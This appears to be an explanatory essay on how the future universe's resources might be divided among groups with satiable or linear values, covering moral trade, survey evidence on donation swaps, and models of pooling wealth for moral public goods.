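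When value has an upper limit, whether a small share is nearly enough depends on what the limit applies to. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity's contribution may be a tiny addition to a very large total, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough stretch. Suppose value is *x*/(*x* + *h*), where *x* is the total amount of good in the universe, measured in units of what humanity could produce with all its resources, and *h* is one millionth. If there is nothing good anywhere else, 0.01% of humanity's resources achieves 99% of the value humanity could add. If civilizations elsewhere already produce a thousand units of good, the same share achieves only about 0.01%, so someone whose values seemed satiable would in practice value humanity's resources almost linearly.

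Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove more generally that many non-additive axiologies come to agree with some additive one when there is a large enough population that present choices cannot affect. An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better, and a non-additive one does not simply add up the value of separate lives. Average utilitarianism, for example, ranks worlds by average well-being. If no one else exists, it counts one small, extremely happy community as being as good as a universe full of equally happy people. But if *N* people with average well-being *a* already exist elsewhere, adding *n* people with average well-being *w* raises the overall average by *n*(*w* − *a*)/(*N* + *n*). When *N* is far larger than *n*, this is almost exactly proportional to *n*, so an average utilitarian would want as many happy people as possible, provided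 they were happier than the background average.

To avoid this, someone could place the limit on the difference that humanity makes and ignore what happens elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such a person could then prefer one plan even when another gave at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value. The limit also has to be low, since a limit far above anything the reachable universe could supply would leave value nearly linear in resources. Some of the remaining systems are fussy because, by their standards, a tiny amount of harm spoils a future. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that only a narrow and rather implausible group of value systems is easygoing.

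This conclusion is less discouraging for division than it sounds. A value system can be fussy because it needs most of the resources or because it needs a very particular use of them. A group can use its own share exactly as it likes, so division is a problem only for groups that need scale. Whether value has an upper limit matters less than how it grows over the resources within reach. The logarithmic curve has no upper limit, yet a third of the universe is nearly enough on it. People can also be content with a share without holding a plausible theory. Moorhouse describes someone who is satisfied if their own "neck of the woods" is as they want it and the rest of the future avoids what they find morally repugnant. This preference is easy to accommodate, even if a philosopher might find it arbitrary.

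### The Milky Way and the other galaxies

The favourable case comes from Moorhouse and MacAskill. People with common-sense values get the Milky Way, and total utilitarians get every other galaxy. Moorhouse and MacAskill call the society in the Milky Way a common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live there at any time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms no one else. War has ended, Earth's environment has recovered and animals suffer very little.

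The Milky Way gives the common-sense group nearly all the value it could have only if that value levels off as resources grow. The society described could fit into a single solar system, so a whole galaxy would leave a vast amount to spare. If value instead follows the logarithmic curve, the Milky Way is worth only about 74% as much as having everything, and reaching 90% takes a 0.01% share of all resources. The utilitarians would still keep 99.99% of their ideal, so the arrangement works even on this less favourable curve, but the common-sense group needs a much larger reserve.

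Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, argues that common-sense values do level off. By their common-sense intuitions, no future is so good that a 0.1% chance of it, with painless extinction otherwise, would be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. On the scale of gambles described earlier, this shows only that the utopia is worth at least 0.1% of the best possible future. Showing that it is worth 90% would require people to prefer the guarantee even to a 90% chance of something better. Many people might, but partly because they think it wrong to gamble with everybody's lives, which is a judgement about choices, not about how good the outcomes are.

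### How many people would hold linear values

Growing wealth could make people's preferences linear in resources without changing what they value, even if nearly everyone seems satiable today because few people have any preferences about distant galaxies. MacAskill and Assadi discuss quasilinear preferences of the form *U* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*), where *x* is what a person spends on themselves and *y* is what they spend on moral goods. The function *f* flattens out quickly, while *g* is close to a straight line.

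Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person's utility is *U* = ln(1 + *x*) + *y*/1000, where *x* is what she spends on herself and *y* is what she spends on her cause. If she has 500 units, she spends them all on herself, because even the last one adds more utility than the 1/1000 it would add if spent on her cause. If she has a million units, she spends 999 on herself and the rest on her cause, for a total utility of about 1,006. Half as much wealth would give her about 506, or roughly half the value, and a 0.01% share, or 100 units, would give her less than 0.5%. She looks satiable at ordinary levels of wealth, but at the larger scale her utility is almost linear in resources, even though she cares only weakly about her cause.

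If most people have even a weak linear preference of this kind, most resources will eventually go toward such preferences. These preferences need not be altruistic. Moorhouse and MacAskill give examples of someone who values 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, someone who collects galaxies, and someone who wants ever more shrines to their own image. Others might want more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has. Each person's desire for status may level off once they are the richest, but if many people want to be the richest, their combined demand has no limit.

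The giving of today's rich provides little support for the idea that wealth makes people altruistic. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% real return. They estimate that billionaires give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that income. The comparison is rough, because some may plan to give much more later. It also does not show that billionaires are satiable, since someone who keeps accumulating wealth long after meeting every ordinary need may have a preference that does not level off.

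Linear camps could also come to control more resources than they start with. People who care as much about the distant future as about the present have more reason to save, and might have more children, but this process is slow, and an early and permanent division could stop it. Trade is faster. Someone who discounts the future by 2% a year values a resource available in a thousand years at about two billionths of one available now, so a patient buyer could acquire a claim on it for almost nothing. Satiable camps would also have reason to sell what they do not need. If a hundred camps each start with 1% and most are content with a millionth, a linear camp could buy nearly all of the surplus by offering something the others want more, such as help in the present. Several linear camps would compete for that surplus, and their fractions would still add up to about 1.

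Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a rough guess at how much altruists, or holders of the correct moral view if there is one, would control among people with linear preferences. If one person in *N* has altruistic preferences when bargaining takes place, they guess that about 10 in *N* of the people with roughly linear preferences of any kind will be altruists. For example, if one person in a thousand is an altruist, about 1% of people with linear preferences are. If all altruists have linear preferences, this implies that about a tenth of the whole population has roughly linear preferences.

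The guess balances two considerations. Cosmic-scale values are rare today and unusually common among altruists, which suggests that altruists would be overrepresented among people who hold them. But greater wealth and reflection with the help of superintelligent AI could lead many other people to adopt linear values. Neither consideration yields a factor of ten, and the guess is based on numbers of people, while shares depend on power. It also cannot hold when more than one person in ten is an altruist, since the fraction would then exceed 1. Even so, it shows that a small minority of altruists might reach only a percent or so of their ideal without gains from trade.

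Even this may be optimistic, because people with similar linear values can still be rivals. Two classical utilitarians who both want the greatest possible sum of pleasure may still disagree about what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it and which experiences are best. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such open questions "free parameters". They see little reason for different people to settle on the same answers if there are no objective moral facts, and even if there are, people may not care enough to act on them.

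One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, an EA Forum summary of MacAskill and Assadi's paper, argues that moral disagreement could shrink. People who want to do whatever is in fact best, but are unsure what that is, should move toward the same degrees of belief as they pool their information. The argument does not cover people with fixed commitments. Someone committed to helping chickens and someone committed to helping cows will still disagree however much information they share. The argument also relies on theorems that assume people start from the same prior beliefs, which people with rival moral starting points may not. Still, if it works for many altruists, they would form one large linear camp instead of many small ones.

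Some linear camps might also need only some of the resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that a total utilitarian could try to maximize the chance of creating infinite value or to reach agreements with distant civilizations. The utilitarian would make the most promising attempts first, so further resources would add less and less. Moorhouse and MacAskill leave the idea open, and note that if some infinite amounts of value are better than others, these utilitarians might again want as much as possible.

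### Is the future all or nothing?

How people divide the universe also affects how they should try to improve the future. Under Bostrom's Maxipok rule of thumb, people who want to do the most impartial good should maximize the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The rule makes most sense if all the futures that avoid catastrophe are about equally good. MacAskill and Assadi call a strict form of this assumption Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, possible futures fall into two clusters, one close to worthless and one of high value, and no action can move a future outside them.

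If a catastrophe counts as zero, the expected value of the future is *PK*, where *P* is the chance of avoiding catastrophe and *K* is the expected value if humanity avoids it. An action that changes these from *P*₀ and *K*₀ to *P*₁ and *K*₁ changes expected value by (*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀). The first term comes from survival and the second from how good the future is. In MacAskill and Assadi's example, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make all later civilization 5% worse. The first term adds 1% of *K*₀ and the second subtracts 5%, so expected value falls, but the policy is still the better choice under maxipok because it lowers the risk of extinction.

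A division of resources undermines Dichotomy because it can produce any value between the two clusters. Suppose that a linear value system is correct, that a camp devoted to it holds 30% of resources, and that the other camps produce almost nothing of value by its standards. The future is then about 30% as good as the best one, and a slightly larger share would make it slightly better. If the chance of survival is 80%, giving that camp one more percentage point of resources is as valuable as raising the chance of survival by about 2.7 points. This does not show which increase is easier to achieve.

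A commenter on *Against Maxipok* argues that MacAskill and Assadi attack a stronger claim than Bostrom needed. The commenter prefers a weaker form of Dichotomy, on which most ways of permanently losing the best outcomes leave less than 10% of the value that was otherwise possible, and so are themselves existential catastrophes. The commenter accepts that a 50–50 split of the universe would be an exception. But the 10% threshold is awkward for larger groups, because the shares of their ideals that linear camps reach sum to 1. If eleven equal linear camps divided everything, each would reach about 9% of its ideal, so this fair settlement would be an existential catastrophe for all eleven when measured against having everything.

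Another reply is that division may support Dichotomy if there are very many groups. Good and bad choices in different territories would average out, so most divided futures would be about equally good, and preventing extinction before the division would matter most. This averaging does occur if the groups choose independently. If each has a 10% chance of using its territory in the best way, the proportion of resources used well typically varies by about nine points with ten groups, but by only 0.3 points with 10,000. However, a narrow spread does not make the average hard to change. If a shared education or a widely used AI adviser raised every group's chance from 10% to 11%, the average proportion used well would also rise by one point. Common influences like these would also make the groups' choices less independent, which would weaken the averaging.

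The case for Dichotomy is much stronger for satiable values when there are many groups. Suppose there are a thousand equal groups and each has a 1% chance of adopting a particular satiable value system. The chance that at least one adopts it is over 99.99%, and a thousandth of all resources gives 92.5% on the logarithmic curve. Unless other groups do things that its holders abhor, almost every future that reaches such a division is close to ideal by their standards, and the main danger is a catastrophe before the division.

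## Trade between value systems

Rival value systems that are linear in resources can sometimes gain by trading. If they want different kinds of resources, or can agree on a use that suits them all, each can get a fraction of the value it would get from controlling everything, and those fractions can add up to more than 1.

### Moral trade

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. After such a trade, each party thinks that the world is better or that its own obligations are better met, much as two children who prefer each other's packed lunches can both gain by swapping.

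In Ord's first example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty, thinks animals don't matter morally, and eats meat because it is slightly more convenient. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1% of her income to the poor. Paul makes a small sacrifice, and several hundred dollars a year go to a cause he cares about. Victoria, who used to give about $100 a year to poverty charities, roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost.

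People with directly opposed views can trade too. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Since the two donations would roughly cancel out, they agree to send the whole $2,000 to Oxfam, which both support. If each instead thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's, each would value the two original donations together as much as a net $500 to their own side. Each should still accept the deal if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaigners.

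Not every trade between people with different morals is a moral trade. If two charities with different aims exchange a car for a website redesign, both aims benefit, but Ord calls this regular trade because the gain comes from the charities' different needs. Only one party to a moral trade needs a moral motive. Someone who morally objects to eating meat could pay a stranger to stop, which Ord calls a mixed moral trade.

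The political scientist Pelc, in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, defines moral trade more narrowly than Ord does. If a Jewish and a Christian colleague swap shifts so that each can keep their own holy days, Pelc doesn't count the swap as moral trade, because neither wants to change how the other lives and both benefit from the difference between them. In a moral trade, each party would rather the other shared its values. Two camps that swap galaxies and care only about their own territory are therefore making an ordinary trade by Pelc's test, though the swap fits Ord's definition because their values make them want different galaxies.

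Moral trade also differs from everyday compromise, in which people meet halfway on a disputed question. Paul gives up meat entirely, while Victoria commits to far less than his 10%. But a good compromise can contain a trade. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two groups competing for control of the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, while animal welfarists want to end suffering in the wild even if most habitats disappear. The welfarists might propose removing 60% of the suffering animals, starting with insects and others that the ecologists care about least, and adding lifelike robots that cannot suffer. Tomasik supposes that both sides might find this about 60% as good as total victory. The two scores add up to more than 100% because each side gets its way on what it cares about most.

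### Two kinds of trust

Ord thinks lack of trust is the main practical obstacle. Factual trust, which is confidence that the other party will do what it agreed to do, is harder to establish in moral trade than at a greengrocer's because the service often continues for years and happens out of the buyer's sight. Victoria cannot watch every meal Paul eats. But the parties can use familiar remedies. They can inspect each other's receipts, end the deal if they find cheating, or put money in escrow and forfeit it if they break their word.

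Some moral views make people more reliable trading partners than others. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to break a promise will keep their side of a deal. If nobody could enforce the deal and no reputation were at stake, most forms of consequentialism would require breaking it whenever that did more good. Total utilitarians would therefore depend more on enforcement.

Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other party would not have done the same thing anyway. If Paul was about to become a vegetarian, Victoria's money buys no change in his behavior. Contracts don't help, because they govern only what people actually do, and even Paul may not know what he would have done without the deal. Ord thinks the problem is smallest when the deal covers a short period and the parties are friends or have a reputation for honesty.

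The blog post *Counterfactual Trust* (2014) notes that shoppers rarely have to wonder what a seller would have done without the trade. Nobody buying milk worries that the store would otherwise have given it away. The worry arises when someone offers, for a fee, not to build a second storey that would block a neighbour's view of the sea. The neighbour cannot tell whether the plan is genuine or a way to get paid, and such offers can border on extortion. A busy market in vegetarianism might similarly lead people to eat meat only so that they could sell a promise to stop.

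Ord accepts that such incentives could destroy much of the value of moral trade in some areas, but doubts that they could make trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers of a certain kind if they came to believe those offers made things worse. This argument is weaker when there are many buyers, because each buyer gets the full benefit of their own deal, while everyone is affected by the bad behavior it encourages in others.

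Future technology might solve one problem, factual trust, much better than the other. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that superintelligent AI could make contracts iron-clad. Distance might still be an obstacle. Tomasik points out that if delegates from across the Virgo Supercluster, which is 110 million light years wide, met at its centre, the most distant would need 110 million years for the round trip. It is also unclear what would stop a distant galaxy from destroying the inspectors sent to check on it. He suggests that each galaxy could contain a mix of factions that monitor one another.

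How much counterfactual trust camps would need, meaning trust about what each would have done without the trade, depends on what they trade. If a camp hands over a galaxy it could have used itself, the buyer needs little of this trust, because the camp clearly would not have given the galaxy away. The buyer needs more if the camp sells a change in its own plans, such as a promise to give the inhabitants of its territory more freedom. The camp might have given them that freedom anyway, or planned a harsher society so that it could get something in return for softening it.

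### What future camps could exchange

Investors often trade because they disagree about what will happen, and Forethought thinks such trades would be less common if everyone had superintelligent advice. Differences in values would remain, and several kinds could make trade beneficial.

Camps may want different resources. In Tomasik's example, a camp that wants as many paperclips as possible needs planets rich in iron and carbon, while a camp that wants flourishing simulated minds needs stars for energy. Some people might also especially value certain locations, such as the solar system or unusually beautiful parts of the cosmos, while others would accept any galaxy of the same size. Timing matters too, since impatient camps would accept little in exchange for their claims on the distant future.

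Value systems can also gain from trade when their attitudes to risk differ. Even a very advanced civilization might not know whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. Suppose a satiable camp wants a single safe home and owns three distant galaxies, each with an independent 50% chance of being empty. It has an 87.5% chance of getting its home. If it trades all three for one galaxy that is certainly empty, the chance rises to 100%. A linear camp that accepts the trade gives up one empty galaxy and receives one and a half empty ones on average, so both camps gain.

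Two camps that prefer different materials can both gain by trading. Suppose there are 100 equal units of territory, 50 rich in planets and 50 rich in stars. Camp P values a planet-rich unit three times as much as a star-rich one, and camp S has the opposite preference. Both have linear values and care only about what they hold. Each camp would score 50 × 3 + 50 × 1 = 200 points on its own scale if it held everything. If each gets 25 units of each kind, it has 25 × 3 + 25 × 1 = 100 points, or 50% of its ideal. If P then trades all its star-rich units for S's planet-rich ones, each camp still has 50 units but now scores 50 × 3 = 150 points, or 75%.

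The gain depends on how strongly each camp prefers its favourite kind. If each values it *r* times as much as the other kind, each reaches *r*/(*r* + 1) after the swap.

| How much more each camp values its favourite kind | Even split | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| No more (*r* = 1) | 50% | 50% |
| 3 times | 50% | 75% |
| 9 times | 50% | 90% |
| 99 times | 50% | 99% |

Trade is possible even if only one camp has a preference. Suppose S finds all territory equally good and P still prefers planets three to one. If they swap units one for one, P rises to 75% and S stays at 50%. S could hold out for better terms. If P keeps only 40 planet-rich units and gives S the other 60 units, both reach 60%. If P keeps only 33⅓ planet-rich units, P gets 50% and S about 67%. Each of these deals is at least as good as the even split for both camps, and the Pareto test does not rank them. Ord calls the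 improvement over what would happen without a deal the "moral surplus". How the parties divide it depends on how they negotiate, and they may waste much of it.

Some opportunities cannot be divided. Ord describes two people who could achieve more by working on one project together, although each thinks that joining the other's project would be slightly worse than continuing alone. They could take turns if the chance came up every week. If it comes up only once, they could toss a coin, or the person whose project they choose could move some donations to the other's preferred charity. Two camps that could settle a galaxy only by working together might make similar deals.

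Camps can also trade without exchanging territory if they find a hybrid good. Forethought's example is a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise, which might satisfy people who care only about bliss as well as people who care mainly about wisdom. Suppose two linear camps hold shares *s* and 1 − *s* of the resources, and a hybrid good is *a* times as good as the best use of resources by the first camp's values and *b* times as good by the second's. If they devote everything to the hybrid, the first camp achieves a fraction *a* of its ideal and the second achieves *b*. Both gain if *a* > *s* and *b* > 1 − *s*, which requires *a* + *b* > 1. With equal shares, a hybrid that scores 80% for both raises each camp from 50% to 80% of its ideal.

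### Why the gains are limited

Two equal camps whose values are linear in resources can at most double their value through trade, because each starts with 50% of the value it could get from all the resources and cannot exceed 100%. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) illustrates this with two people who own a galaxy each. One cares about pleasure and the other about freedom. Each could adjust their society a little to suit the other, but even if both galaxies ended up 99.999% perfect on both views, each owner would only double the value they had.

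With more camps, the potential gains from trade are larger but harder to achieve. A hundred equal linear camps each start at 1% of their maximum value, so a hundredfold gain is possible in principle. Forethought points out that this would require a hybrid good that is nearly optimal for all hundred value systems at once, and doubts that one would usually exist. Swapping territory is also limited. If there are a hundred equal kinds of territory and each camp values a different kind three times as much as the rest, a perfect exchange gets each camp to only 3/(3 + 99), or about 2.9%. To reach 99%, each would have to value its favourite kind about 9,800 times as much as the others. But a hybrid that scored only 5% on all hundred systems would still give every camp five times what it started with.

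Pelc argues that if trade is frictionless, a population in which each person cares intensely about one issue and is indifferent to all the others would be as well satisfied as a population that agreed about everything. In his example, a vegetarian agrees to use only open-source software, and an advocate of such software agrees to stop eating meat. This works because one person can easily do both. Camps in a divided universe want to use the same matter for different purposes, so Pelc's result applies to them only if a hybrid good can serve those purposes at once.

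Hybrids may be especially rare among linear value systems, because each is best satisfied by a very specific use of resources. Forethought concludes that large mutual gains between these systems are unlikely.

Groups with similar values may gain less from trading with each other than groups with very different values. Forethought imagines Annie and Bob, who both think spiritual worship is important but worship different deities, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob agree that no single activity can worship both deities, so they have little to trade. Either would probably gain more by trading with Claudia. Annie might build her shrines in forests that Claudia wants to preserve. Two classical utilitarians who disagree about which experiences are the most pleasant could be in the same position as Annie and Bob.

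Small gains from trade can also be good news, because they can mean that each side already values what the other does with its share. If Annie thought worship of Bob's deity was worth half as much as worship of her own, an even split would already give her 75% of her ideal. Small gains are discouraging when each thinks the other's worship is worthless.

The twofold limit does not apply when a linear value system buys resources that satiable ones don't need. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* describes an auction of space after AI has transformed the economy. Most bidders are "easygoers", who push up prices in and around the Milky Way and care little about anything further away. "Bodhisattvas", who want to fill the universe with diverse flourishing beings, compete for the distant galaxies with "rivals", whose linear goals are incompatible with theirs. If everyone has the same wealth,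 *B* bodhisattvas competing with *R* rivals get *B*/(*R* + *B*) of the value they want. If one bidder in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, the bodhisattvas have 0.01% of all wealth but get about half of all resources, about 5,000 times their share of wealth. If there are three rivals for each bodhisattva, the bodhisattvas get a quarter, however much space the easygoers give up.

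When most value systems are linear in resources, the larger gains have to come from other sources, such as pooling resources for something they all value at least a little.

### Whether people would accept such trades

Pelc tested people's willingness to trade in two surveys of about 4,300 Americans, timed to the run-up to the 2024 presidential election. The first had 2,244 respondents, with quotas for party, sex and age. Each imagined having $100 for a political cause and meeting someone who planned to give $100 to the opposite side. The causes were Democratic and Republican for half the respondents, and pro-choice and pro-life for the other half. In the scenario, a friend suggested that both people instead send their money to a charity the respondent had chosen from a children's hospital, an animal shelter and an environmental organization.

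Large majorities accepted (86.2% for party donations and 73% for donations on abortion). People with stronger views on the issue were less willing to accept, though most still did.

Before answering, some respondents read a short explanation of logrolling, in which members of Congress trade votes on each other's bills. Pelc expected this to make the deal seem normal, but it made people less willing. The effect was stronger among respondents whose other answers leaned toward duty-based moral reasoning, and it disappeared among those who leaned toward judging acts by their consequences. Perhaps the comparison reminded people of a kind of politics they disapprove of.

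Pelc also asked what might make respondents think twice. The most common specific worry was that Taylor would not keep the deal, chosen by 27% of those asked about parties and 23% of those asked about abortion. "I would be betraying my beliefs" was chosen by 4% of the party group and 12% of the abortion group. Together with those who thought people should not make deals over political or moral beliefs at all, they made up 18% of the party group and 29% of the abortion group, where these principled objections outnumbered worries about cheating.

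The second survey made the deal less attractive. It ran from 1 to 4 November 2024, in the last days of the campaign. Its 2,139 respondents all identified as Democrats or Republicans, and the neutral cause was the conservation of public parks. About 83% still accepted. Acceptance was 88% among moderate partisans and 78% among strong ones. It was almost the same whether the other person was described as a moderate opponent (82%) or a strongly committed one (83%). Atheists were more willing to accept than believers, and believers were less willing the more religion mattered to them.

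Pelc suggests that the opponent's strength had no effect because people's dislike of dealing with committed opponents cancelled out the bigger moral gain from persuading them to hold back. His formula offers a simpler explanation. Each person's payoff is γ times the money given to their own party, minus γ times the money given to the other party, plus α times the money given to the parks, where γ measures how strongly they feel about politics. If both keep the deal, each gains 200α whatever either person's γ is, so the opponent's commitment should not matter. The temptation to cheat does increase with γ, because someone who breaks the deal while the other keeps it gains an extra 100γ − 100α. Strong partisans may thus have more reason to cheat and, if they assume others are like them, to expect cheating.

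Neither survey involved real money, so the high acceptance rates may not carry over to actual donations. The scenarios also removed the problem of counterfactual trust by stating what the other person would otherwise do. The nearest real test, a website called RePledge that would have matched opposing donations in the 2012 presidential election, never carried out a trade. Ord reports that the Federal Election Commission split 3–3 on the legal questions and presumes that the legal questions stopped the site. Pelc writes that the commission eventually approved it but that its founder lacked the estimated $2 million it needed. Vote swapping has had more success. In the 2000 and 2004 elections, websites let thousands of voters in different states offer to vote for each other's preferred candidates, and a federal appeals court later held that such efforts were lawful when no money changed hands.

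Pelc also tested whether trading would make opponents more tolerant of each other. Half the respondents in the second survey answered questions about the other party after learning that their partner had agreed to the deal, and the other half answered them before the trade came up. Those who had learned of the deal were more tolerant, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the later abstract of *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, Pelc is more hopeful, writing that the evidence suggests trading may itself foster political tolerance.

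The drop among people with strong views is the most worrying result for camps dividing the universe, since these people would be likely to lead the negotiations. The kind of offer they receive may matter as much as its size. Tomasik notes that offering people money to give up a sacred value tends to harden their resistance, but they are more open to the other side's concessions on sacred values. Camps that rejected an offer of galaxies might therefore still accept a promise about something they hold sacred.

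### Starting holdings

All the examples so far assumed a disagreement point. As Ord notes, nobody freely accepts a trade that leaves them worse off than they would be at that point, so trade can make everyone better off but cannot correct the disagreement point itself.

The planets and stars example shows how much the starting point matters. Suppose camp P begins with 90% of each kind of territory and camp S with 10%, and each still values its favourite kind three times as much as the other. Before trading, P is at 90% of its ideal and S at 10%. S has only five planet-rich units to trade. If they exchange one for one, P rises to 95% and S to 15%. If S negotiates well enough to capture the whole surplus, it gets three star-rich units for each planet-rich one and reaches 30%, while P stays at 90%. With the same values and total territory but an even start, a one-for-one exchange would have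 brought S to 75%. Negotiating skill can move S between 10% and 30%, but S can only get more than that from a different starting allocation.

The same is true of the auction. The bodhisattvas' share of distant space depends on their wealth relative to their rivals', so doubling every rival's wealth before the bidding would cut that share from a half to a third. If a value system's supporters own nothing, they cannot bid, however good its claim. Ord says that a moral trade is guaranteed to be an improvement only by the standards of those who take part. He thinks widespread trade is unlikely to make the world worse by other people's standards, provided that people of all views take part, but people without holdings cannot.

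Whoever sets the starting holdings therefore largely decides how much weight each value system gets. Trade can look neutral because everyone consents to each exchange, but they need not have consented to the holdings that made it necessary. Tomasik accepts as unavoidable that bargains between camps will reflect their power, though many people would think it fairer to give everyone an equal say.

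## Pooling shares for goods that many people value

Two equal camps with linear values can at most double their value by trading with each other, but many camps can gain far more by pooling their resources. Forethought's paper on moral public goods begins with a million people who each own a distant galaxy. An owner can fill it with simulated copies of themselves or with "consensium", Forethought's term for something that everyone values, such as hedonium or civilizations of flourishing people. Each owner has linear values and cares a thousand times as much about a galaxy of their own copies as about a galaxy of consensium, and hardly at all about anyone else's copies.

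Suppose a million owners each control one galaxy, and each values a galaxy of their own copies at 1,000 points and a galaxy of consensium at one. Without an agreement, every owner makes copies. If they all switch to consensium, each loses 1,000 points and gains a million, because every galaxy is now worth one point to every owner. Everyone is a thousand times better off by their own standards, although they care no more about consensium than before. In general, if *N* equal owners value their private good *r* times as much as the shared one, pooling everything multiplies each owner's value by *N*/*r*. With *r* at 1,000, a thousand owners would only break even, and a hundred would lose nine tenths of their value.

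A moral public good is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. The economist Milton Friedman gave the example of poverty relief in 1962. Poverty distressed him, and he benefited equally from its relief whether he or someone else paid, so people might all be willing to give if they knew that others would. The AI researcher Paul Christiano later named the concept in a post called *Moral public goods*, which describes an imaginary kingdom of a million peasants and a thousand nobles. Suppose that each noble is as rich as 10,000 peasants, that a coin does a peasant 10,000 times as much good as it does a noble, and that a noble cares about any one peasant a millionth as much as about themselves. A noble who gives a peasant a coin values the peasant's benefit at only a hundredth of what the coin was worth to them. But a tax of one coin on every noble sends a thousand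 coins to the peasants, which each noble values at ten times the cost of their own coin. Each noble would therefore vote for the tax, even though they would refuse to donate on their own.

### Where the threshold lies

Forethought's main model has ten billion people, $100 trillion and three goods that each cost $1 a unit. Each person's utility is

*u* = √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*

where *x* is what the person spends on basics such as food and shelter, *y* is what they spend on copies of themselves, and *g* is what everyone together spends on consensium.

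People put each dollar where it adds the most utility. A dollar spent on copies always adds 0.025. A dollar spent on basics adds 1/(2√*x*), which falls to 0.025 when *x* reaches 400. A dollar spent on consensium adds 5 × 10⁻¹², one five-billionth as much as a dollar spent on copies. Someone who owned all $100 trillion would therefore spend $400 on basics and everything else on copies. If ten billion people each have $10,000 and act separately, each spends $400 on basics, $9,600 on copies and nothing on consensium.

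Now suppose everyone agrees to match whatever each of them gives. If each person gives one dollar, ten billion dollars go into consensium, which each person values at 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05. That is twice what a dollar spent on copies adds, so nobody buys copies. Basics add less than 0.05 per dollar once *x* passes 100, so each person keeps $100 for basics and gives $9,900.

| Who owns the $100 trillion | Basics | Copies | Consensium | Utility of each owner |
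|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | nearly all | $0 | 2.5 trillion |
| Ten billion people, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 | 260 |
| Ten billion people, coordinated | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion | 505 |

Coordination almost doubles each person's utility, which is a much smaller gain than the galaxy owners' thousandfold one. Consensium beats copies only if *N* × 5 × 10⁻¹² is greater than 0.025, which requires more than five billion people. The gain is small because ten billion is only twice that number. Spending changes abruptly at the threshold. If four billion people shared the same wealth and coordinated, they would spend nothing on consensium, while six billion would spend more than 98% on it.

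The agreement is a Pareto improvement over dispersed ownership without coordination, but a sole owner would lose almost everything by sharing the wealth. In the model, other people therefore have a reason to want power dispersed, but a ruler has no reason to disperse it. Large owners would also resist complete pooling because, leaving basics aside, a person gains from it only if they hold less than 1/*r* of all resources. This threshold is $20,000 in the main model, or twice the average, and a thousand galaxies in the galaxy example. Rich owners might still accept a flat charge, because every dollar they paid would bring in a dollar from each of the others.

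How widely power would have to be spread depends on *r*, and there is almost no evidence about its value. Forethought finds ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and ratios as high as a few billion somewhat plausible.

### Other kinds of preference

These results depend on linear values for both copies and consensium. Forethought also considers several other preferences, and dispersing power does not always help. The table gives the percentage of all resources that goes to the shared good. The first row is the main model, and the other rows apply invented numbers to the kinds of preferences Forethought discusses.

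| Preferences | One ruler | Many owners, no coordination | Many owners, coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with a threshold of five billion people | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Square root for both goods, 10,000 owners | 1% | 0.0001% | 99% |
| Private wants that stop at one unit, 1,000 owners | 99.9% | 33% | 33% |
| A fixed 5% of every budget | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In the square-root row, utility is √*x* + *k*√*g*, where *x* is private spending, *g* is spending on the shared good, and *k* is 0.1. A single ruler spends *k*² times as much on the shared good as on private goods. With *N* uncoordinated owners the ratio falls to *k*²/*N*, because each has unmet private wants and none considers the benefit to the others. Coordination raises the ratio to *k*²*N*. The shared good therefore gets less funding when power is dispersed without coordination than when one ruler holds it.

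The third row is the case in which a ruler does better than even coordinated owners. Utility is min(1, *x*) + *kg*, so private spending adds nothing after one unit. Suppose there are 1,500 units in total and *k* is 0.0001. A ruler uses one unit and puts the other 1,499 into the shared good. A thousand owners use one unit each, which leaves 500 for the shared good. Coordination doesn't change this, because a unit put into the shared good is worth only a tenth as much as a unit used privately, even counting its benefit to all thousand owners. If *Nk* were above 1, coordinated owners would give up even their private units and do slightly better than the ruler.

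The ruler's advantage depends on the ruler caring about the shared good. If a few of a thousand owners care nothing for it, total funding hardly changes, but a ruler who cares nothing for it funds none. Concentrating power is therefore risky even with preferences that favour it, because the outcome depends on one person's values.

Spending a fixed share of one's budget on a good fits how people behave now. Forethought observes that people rarely give a much larger share of their income after learning that some charities do far more good than they had thought. Such preferences could arise if a person contained two equally powerful sub-agents, one selfish and one moral, bargaining over the budget. Matching would make the shared good cheaper for such people but would not lead them to spend more on it.

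A commenter on Christiano's post suggests that if people really valued a world without extreme poverty, they would have tried harder to coordinate on ending it, so perhaps they give mainly to see themselves as good. The commenter later admitted overlooking the World Bank and the international target of spending 0.7% of national income on aid. Still, people who give for their self-image would have little reason to join a pool just because it multiplied their gift.

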